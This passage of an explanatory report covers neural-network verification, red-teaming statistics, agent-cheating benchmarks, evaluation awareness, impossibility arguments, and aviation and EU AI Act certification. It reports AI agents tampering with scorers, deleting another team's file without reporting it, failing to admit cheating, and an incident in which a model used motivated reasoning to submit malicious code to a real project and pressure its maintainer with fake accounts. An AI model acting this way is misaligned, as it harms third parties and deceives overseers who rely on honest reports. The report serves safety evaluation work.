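The strongest objection is that proof length also depends on noise. A researcher might know exactly how a transformer finds the largest number and still need a long proof, because the only way to show that the noise is harmless is to multiply it out. Gross and colleagues answer that difficulties with proofs are difficulties with understanding. This assumes there is more to understand, but they also suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors do not add up.

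A short proof may also require less understanding than it seems. Proof length measures the work of checking a proof but not of finding it. For example, some of the proofs by Gross and colleagues use a table of how far the other numbers must be below the largest. Computing this table in the obvious way takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the proof only has to store and check the table. A program could find such a table by trial and error without anyone learning how the network works. Certified training likewise produces networks with short robustness proofs, even if nobody knows which features the networks use.

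A short proof with a tight guarantee is good evidence that the explanation captures what matters for the claim, but a loose guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. Comparing explanations of the same network, as Wu and colleagues did, avoids part of the problem because the noise is the same for each. The comparison still depends on the skill of the person writing the proofs, and Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs for their rivals' explanations as well as their own.

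### Estimates without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, now looks for good estimates instead of proofs. A proof has to allow for all the small errors pointing the same way. When making an estimate, researchers can assume that the errors mostly cancel, as random noise does in an image classifier, but they risk being wrong.

ARC wants to apply such estimates to rare outputs. A model that does something dangerous once in a billion inputs will probably pass a test with a million inputs, but it may well fail after release. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared several methods on small language models. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the output, then corrects for this by giving them less weight, so an input made 1,000 times more common counts for 1/1,000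 as much. The two versions of this method had average losses of 2.2 to 3.3, compared with 3.8 to 6.1 for methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values and 6.5 to 6.9 for a constant guess.

Importance sampling has the same weakness as an attack, because it must first find inputs that produce the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that it often finds none for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. The paper proposes dividing a rare event into a series of more common steps. Six steps that each have a probability of one in ten, for example, give a total probability of one in a million.

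ARC has since turned to simpler networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes the goal of showing that methods based on a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first success, from 2026, on networks with random weights. The method calculates the approximate distribution of values in each layer from the distribution in the layer before, without ever running the network.

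The first step is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a ReLU unit has weights of 3 and 4 on two independent standard normal inputs. Its weighted sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer exactly normal or independent, so the method also tracks the most important deviations.

On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, about 330,000 weights in all, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. It often took more time, because ARC had not optimised the program. The saving in operations was even greater for rare events. The method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%, using about as many operations as it would take to sample a million inputs. A sample of that size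 would probably contain no such event.

The method does not yet work on trained networks. Training creates specific patterns that can matter far more than the deviations the method tracks, and there are too many possible patterns to track them all. ARC hopes to give the estimator advice about which patterns to track and to update that advice after every training step.

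## Large language models: adversarial testing without a complete specification

The small transformers had tasks with one right answer for every input. But users can ask a chatbot for anything, many replies are acceptable, and some of the most important requirements, such as "do not deceive the user", lack a precise definition that a program could check. Developers therefore test language models mainly by trying to make them fail, and the results are often hard to interpret.

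### From pixels to words

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't make a small change to a word the way they can brighten a pixel by 0.06. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a small step along it usually leads to a point that matches no token. The attacker therefore has to choose among whole tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

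Researchers also have no agreed perturbation set for text. Changing an image within a small enough epsilon clearly leaves its correct label the same, but changing only a few words of a text can change its label. "Take the tablets with food" and "Never take the tablets with food" differ by one word and mean opposite things, while "Have your pills at mealtimes" shares no words with the first and means nearly the same. Real attackers also have no reason to stay close to an existing text, so testers usually allow any input.

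The lack of a specification is harder to overcome. Deception, for example, is hard to specify because a true statement can mislead, and a false one may be an honest mistake or a line in a story the user asked for. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true and what the user will conclude, and the text alone may not reveal either. In practice, testers describe the forbidden behaviour in ordinary language, and a person or another language model judges whether each transcript matches the description, so the results include the judge's mistakes.

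### How testers search for failures

Before a release, developers and outside institutes employ red teams, people who try to make the model break its rules. Gray Swan (2025), a security startup, reports that participants in a month-long public competition held with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made 1.8 million attempts to get 44 kinds of harmful behaviour from 22 models. They succeeded 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts. For a competition in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. The lower rate doesn't show that models became safer, because the models and the participants were different.

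A rate per attempt can also make a model look safer than it is. The most resistant model in the November competition, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The rate also depends on the participants' skill, and the average includes many people who never succeeded, since only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model.

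Language models can do some of the adversarial testing. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and a classifier to flag offensive replies, and found tens of thousands of them. Rewarding the first model for drawing out offensive replies made its questions more effective but less varied, so a higher success rate did not mean that the search had covered more kinds of failure.

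Newer auditing agents run whole scenarios. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests with one of them, Petri. A language model simulates the tested model's entire environment, including file contents and server responses. The tested model can attempt something dangerous without affecting anyone, but it may notice that its environment is simulated.

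Stronger attacks have lowered the reported strength of defences for language models, as they did for image classifiers. Using such attacks, Milad Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that twelve published defences were far weaker than first reported.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 requests at random from those that users send, and the model handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

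p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is at most about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. For n clean trials, the upper limit is approximately 3/n. A model with a 0.1% failure rate that answers a million requests a day still fails about 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

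The limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test sample. A sample of 3,000 ordinary Go games might contain only one or two of the rings that defeat KataGo, but the attacker produced them in almost every game. Attackers of language models also choose their inputs. The methods for estimating rare outputs need fewer runs, but they too assume a known distribution of inputs.

The trials must also be independent. Running each of 100 scenarios 30 times gives 3,000 runs but tells you little about a 101st scenario. And the judge must catch the failures. If it misses half of them at random, the same result of no detected failures only limits the failure rate to 0.2%.

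### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

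A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), and the rest come from the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
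| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be chance. The low scores are harder to interpret. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also scores 0.8%, but for a customer whose work resembles that one scenario, the relevant figure is 20%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check what Gray Swan counts as cheating.

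Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on tests of hacking skill. When asked, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating either. AISI searched the transcripts with another language model, which misses some cases, so AISI treats the rates it found as lower limits.

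Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect their use automatically, without a judge. As with the faults that Stephen Casper and colleagues planted in an image classifier, the count is reliable for what was planted, but other kinds of cheating may go unnoticed.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

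UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. During the run, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated person in the exercise.

This could have been an honest mistake. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

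When asked about an attack with about four additions in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the model continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in three of 25 runs after the researchers also added a section telling it not to. A tester who had only asked questions would have concluded that the model understood and would respect the limit.

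The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded the model too strongly for finishing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this.

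They also used Petri to run eight models through 100 simulated exercises of the same general kind:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
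| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs without an attack would put the upper bound on Opus 5.5's failure rate at 1%, but these were 100 scenarios run three times each, so the bound for new scenarios is higher. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could process before the exercise ended.

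The rates don't carry over from one kind of test to another. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of these runs, while a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. Opus 5.5 never attacked in these runs but cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may act more recklessly than it would in real use, because it expects nobody to get hurt, so a test can overstate the danger. A test can also understate the danger if the model believes someone is testing its conduct and behaves better than usual.

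Both occurred in AISI's simulations. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models mentioned this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence whether the attack rate fell from 60% to almost zero because the models behaved better or because they recognized tests more often.

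Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it identifies as tests. If it identifies 90% of tests, its measured attack rate is 1%. A later version that identifies 99% has a measured rate of 0.1% and looks ten times safer, yet both versions attack in 10% of real cases.

Excluding runs in which a model mentions being tested would not solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that the company found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. One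 way to measure the effect would be to suppress the internal pattern that accompanies recognition, run the same scenarios again and compare the results.

Testers also can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that nothing was real, since the model in the July incident wrote this and was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They cite an OpenAI figure that 0.76% of the company's internal traffic showed signs of a model believing it was in a simulation.

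### Tracing why a model answered

Interpretability can sometimes explain a failure after testers have found it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a copy built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder, then mapped how the features influenced one another on a single prompt.

In one case, the model began to answer a harmful request that it would normally have refused. The trace suggested that the model had not identified what the request was about until it had started to answer. Features that keep a sentence grammatical and coherent then kept the answer going, and the model refused only when it could begin a new sentence. A possible remedy is to train models to stop in the middle of an answer. But the trace explains only one failure of one model, the copy does not reproduce the original exactly, and the researchers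 reported satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A Gödel-style argument against guardrails

Guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025) of NIST, the US standards institute, argues that no finite set of guardrails can be enough. The argument uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent, mechanically checkable system of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

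Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy forbids. Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words. A checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

1. Pick a number n. For a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
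3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This program has a fixed length, apart from the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is 1,000,000, it takes 20 bits. If the rest takes 50,000 bits, the program has 50,020.
5. If the program ever found a proof, it would output x despite being far shorter than a million bits. The statement would then be false, and the checker never accepts false statements. So it never finds one.

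The checker therefore cannot confirm the statement for any prompt, although the statement is true for infinitely many prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

That conclusion does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a guardrail can decide whether the prompt is harmful without determining that length. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, though useless as a product, because it would stop every attack without proving anything about program lengths. Step 3 of the proof also assumes that a program can list all the forbidden prompts. A program could then eventually recognise each of them as forbidden, which is close to the opposite of the conclusion.

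Vassilev gives a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one case of its proof, programs of at most n bits can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because a false statement has no proof, but the theorem requires a true statement without a proof. With finitely many prompts, a table could in principle list each one as allowed or forbidden, though it would be far too large to build in practice.

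NIST (2026) presented the result as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The advice is sound, but the empirical evidence supports it better: red teams keep finding new failures, and published defences keep proving weaker than reported.

### What bounded specifications still allow

Other impossibility results concern what programs do, which matters for agents that write and run code. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether it may run. The program must never perform one forbidden operation, "opening the safe". Running an unsafe program for long enough reveals the violation, but no method can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

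For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. More generally, a program can carry out any computation and open the safe when the computation ends. A method that confirmed every safe program would detect every computation that never ends, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no such method can exist. For some other rules, such as that every request must eventually get an answer, no method can confirm all the violations either.

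These proofs rule out a gatekeeper that is right about every program over unlimited time, but most uses require less. If the rule covers only the first million steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for that long and watch. This can be slow, because Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs. The gatekeeper can also be allowed to refuse some safe programs. If it admits only programs that contain no instruction for opening the safe, it never admits an unsafe one, but it rejects the Goldbach program even if that program is safe. A sound but incomplete verifier likewise rejects some safe programs to avoid admitting unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle concludes from simulations with 2.2 million random programs that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

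*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies similar theorems to AI systems that modify themselves. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system cannot be both fully general and verifiably safe over time. But a method that fails for some systems may still work for a system designed to be provable, whose developers can refuse any modification that lacks a new proof. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the safety of a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though the computation may take far too long.

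A language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input and output is a finite system, so a computer could in principle answer any precise question about its outputs. In practice, the proofs for GPT-2 cover only the next token after one particular text, and the requirement "do not deceive" is not yet precise enough to check.

Bounded specifications are more useful for the computer on which an agent runs. The rule "no data leaves this machine" is precise, and network controls can enforce it whatever the model writes. Such a rule would have kept the malicious code from reaching the real project in AISI's July test. AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Network controls can't stop an agent from giving its user a false account of what it did. For that problem, developers still depend on tests and on the judges who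 read the transcripts.

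## Aviation rules and EU law: what certifiers accept as evidence

Chatbot developers mostly decide for themselves how much testing is enough. Aircraft equipment manufacturers must convince an aviation authority before their equipment may fly. From December 2027, EU law will also require providers of many other AI systems to make them robust. Because neither aviation rules nor EU law yet sets a minimum robust accuracy, much depends on what evidence the authorities accept.

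### Why the rules for ordinary software do not fit

Aviation authorities want failures that would destroy an aircraft to be extremely rare, usually happening less than once per billion flight hours. Testing alone can't show this, because by the 3/n rule it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. For software, authorities therefore look mainly at how the developer built and checked it. Developers of the most critical programs must trace the code to written requirements and run tests that together execute all of it.

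Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) why these rules reveal little about a neural network. The code mostly multiplies, adds and compares numbers, so a handful of tests can execute all of it, whatever the weights are. No single weight or unit implements a written requirement. An authority therefore needs other evidence that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

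The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its answer learning assurance. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing an industry standard with similar aims. Cofer outlines an early version in four stages:

1. Define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which operators may use the system. Collect data that represent it, and train the model.
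2. Verify the trained model.
3. Turn the model into ordinary software.
4. Show that this software, running on the aircraft's own computer, keeps the properties of the trained model.

Formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about systems, are used mainly in the second stage. The fourth stage matters because rounding can invalidate a proof.

Cofer uses "stability" for what machine-learning researchers call robustness. "Robustness" in Cofer's sense concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, and "generalisation" concerns inputs inside the domain but between the training examples.

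### A network that predicts the life of a bearing

EASA and Collins tried formal methods on a real product in ForMuLA, a joint project that ended in April 2023. The network described in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

Collins also entered networks of this kind in the annual verification competition, with three types of specification:

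- Under small changes to the sensor readings, the estimate may change only by a limited amount. Ladner and colleagues list this as robustness.
- When the readings shift in the direction of more wear, the estimated life must not get longer. The shifts range from 5% to 20%. This property is called monotonicity.
- When the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

The first two are local, meaning each specification covers only inputs close to one recorded input. The requirements that engineers care about are global. For example, a more worn bearing should never get a longer estimate than a less worn one, whatever the readings. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced each global requirement with local ones at points from the test data. They then combined bounds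 on the output, like those in the competition, with simulations to search for violations.

EASA's summary does not include how many properties held. EASA reports that formal methods can check stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. It also describes some formal methods as an efficient way to comply with its objectives. This is the project's main result for certification, because it shows manufacturers that the agency is willing to consider a proof. The project did not certify the network or recommend a particular tool.

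According to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), airlines can already use such algorithms to justify maintenance changes, but only for tasks that do not affect safety. The airline's aviation authority checks that the algorithm is effective and reliable.

### Why proofs around test points leave gaps

Suppose that a much simpler estimator takes one vibration reading v, from 0 to 10, and predicts the remaining life in hours:

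f(v) = 100 − 10v + 50 × max(0, v − 6.8) − 100 × max(0, v − 7) + 50 × max(0, v − 7.2).

The test set contains the ten readings 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, ..., 9.5. At each reading the last three terms add up to zero, so the estimate is a sensible 100 − 10v. A verifier proves that within 0.2 of every test reading, more vibration always means a shorter estimated life.

All ten proofs are correct, but they cover only 40% of the range. Between readings of 6.8 and 7.0, the estimate rises from 32 hours to 40 as the vibration gets worse. If the operational design domain includes every reading from 0 to 10, the estimator violates the requirement within that domain.

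A verifier could easily check the whole range of a single input, but the real network takes many readings over time. With 20 readings, the same spacing would require 10²⁰ test points, and the proofs around them would cover only 0.4²⁰ of the domain, or about one part in 90 million. Many of the remaining combinations could never occur on a real bearing, but someone has to show which ones.

Kirov and colleagues left bounding this gap to future work. Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a later attempt by Collins to guarantee how well a network performs on inputs it has not seen. One method Cofer lists is to limit how steeply the output can change between known points. The slope of the simple estimator never exceeds 60 hours per unit in either direction, and no reading is more than 0.5 from a tested one, so the estimate differs from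 the nearest tested estimate by at most 30 hours. This bound covers the whole range but is loose, since the largest actual difference is 15 hours.

An operational design domain can include conditions that are not in the network's input, such as the type of bearing, how technicians mount the sensor and how often they calibrate it. No proof about the network can establish that an airline keeps to these conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that EASA also expects developers to use the domain to guide how they select and prepare their data, so a mistake in the domain can affect both the training data and the tests.

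Cofer proposes starting with two kinds of system. In the first, a failure would have only minor effects, so ordinary tests against the requirements and a description of the domain and the data might be enough. In the second, a failure could be catastrophic, so the network should have few inputs, with known limits, and the developer should use a proof or extremely dense test data to justify the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. The ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs each, are close to this second kind. Networks that process camera images are still too complex to meet these objectives.

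### Aviation rules are still drafts

EASA has published much guidance on AI but has not yet turned it into final rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and in June 2026 it published a draft of its third concept paper, which extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and higher levels of automation (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general specifications to each area of aviation.

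The agency's objectives state what a developer must show, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that no regulatory guidelines yet prescribe the tools or methods for showing it. A developer can therefore propose a proof, a statistical argument or a large set of tests, but can't know in advance how much evidence of each kind will be enough.

The industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, could settle some of this. Its committee has been working since 2019. In August 2025, EUROCAE invited public comments on a draft (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

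### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

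The fifth paragraph of the article requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of security problem: data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them:

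| Type of high-risk system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Ranking job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | AI in a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

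Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which the Act leaves to sectoral law. The EU must still take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components, and EASA's November 2025 proposal responds to this obligation. The amendment also moved machinery to the products that sectoral law covers.

The bearing estimator would probably not be covered even by the indirect route. Under the amendment, a system is a "safety component" only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A program that only helps an airline schedule maintenance more efficiently does not have that purpose.

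### Standards without a pass mark

The word "appropriate" is imprecise. If a program ranks job applicants by their CVs, an applicant can add words that the program associates with good candidates, just as spammers added innocent words to their emails. A tester could allow up to 20 extra words and measure how often an unsuitable applicant reaches the shortlist, but Article 15 sets neither the number of words nor an acceptable success rate for the attack.

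The EU intends technical standards to fill in such details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and it is listed in the EU's Official Journal.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they have published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. A quality management standard governs how a provider organises its work and does not set a test or threshold for adversarial examples.

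The standard for the fifth paragraph of Article 15 is a draft, prEN 18282, with publication planned for January 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*, 2026). The text, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has sections on adversarial testing, on what testers should assume the attacker knows, and on red teams. The German standards body's entry for the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says the standard will provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. But the section on acceptance criteria covers all types of test in less than a page, so it is unlikely to contain separate numerical limits for different kinds of system.

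The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. Users have to state a property and the set of inputs over which it should hold. One such property is stability, which a related ISO/IEC draft defines as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". This definition leaves the choice of perturbations to the user, so someone who follows the method with a tiny epsilon (the limit on perturbation size) can get a valid proof that shows very little robustness.

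In the United States, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a new edition of their taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on agents and the corresponding mitigations, and the draft has a new index of such attacks. The change reflects the current use of language models as agents, which read web pages, emails and files as they work. An attacker can hide instructions in any of these without talking to the model. NIST intends the taxonomy to give the writers of other standards a common language. It provides names for attacks and possible countermeasures but does not set a level of resistance that a system must reach.

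### Who judges the evidence, and what happens after a change

The main difference between aviation rules and the AI Act is who has to be convinced:

| Regime | Evidence | Who judges it | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed approach | Data, training, verification and monitoring, all linked to the declared domain and the aircraft's safety assessment | The aviation authority | Approval by the authority or an organisation it has approved |
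| AI Act, listed uses | Technical documentation that the system meets Article 15 and the other requirements | Usually the provider itself | New assessment if the change is substantial |
| AI Act, regulated products | The same, as part of the product's existing assessment | Often an independent body, depending on the product | New assessment if the change is substantial |

Under the AI Act, the company that built the CV program usually also decides whether its tests were good enough, though national authorities can check afterwards. One reason to worry about this arrangement is that developers of defences for image classifiers regularly overestimated their models' robustness when they chose the attacks themselves. An aviation authority can question the choice of tests before the system enters service, if it has staff who understand them.

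Authorities also have to decide how far to trust the tools. EASA's conference paper suggests that an AI-based tool used by manufacturers or airlines may need no approval if someone independently checks all its output, but that it needs approval in proportion to the risk if people rely on its output unchecked in safety-related work. By the same reasoning, authorities would favour verifiers whose proofs a separate program can check.

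Changes to the system are harder to handle because a proof about a network covers only one exact set of weights. If Collins retrained the bearing network on another year of data, the proofs about the old version would not apply to the new one, even if the average error had barely changed. EASA asks for configuration control, which means tracking which version is in use, and for monitoring that detects when the data the system receives in service start to differ from the training data.

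Under the AI Act, a provider can describe planned changes in the first assessment, and a system that keeps learning within that plan does not need a new assessment. If the plan only limits the drop in average accuracy, a retrained model could pass even if it is much easier to attack. The provider could instead commit to repeating the same attacks and proofs on every new version and releasing only the versions that pass.
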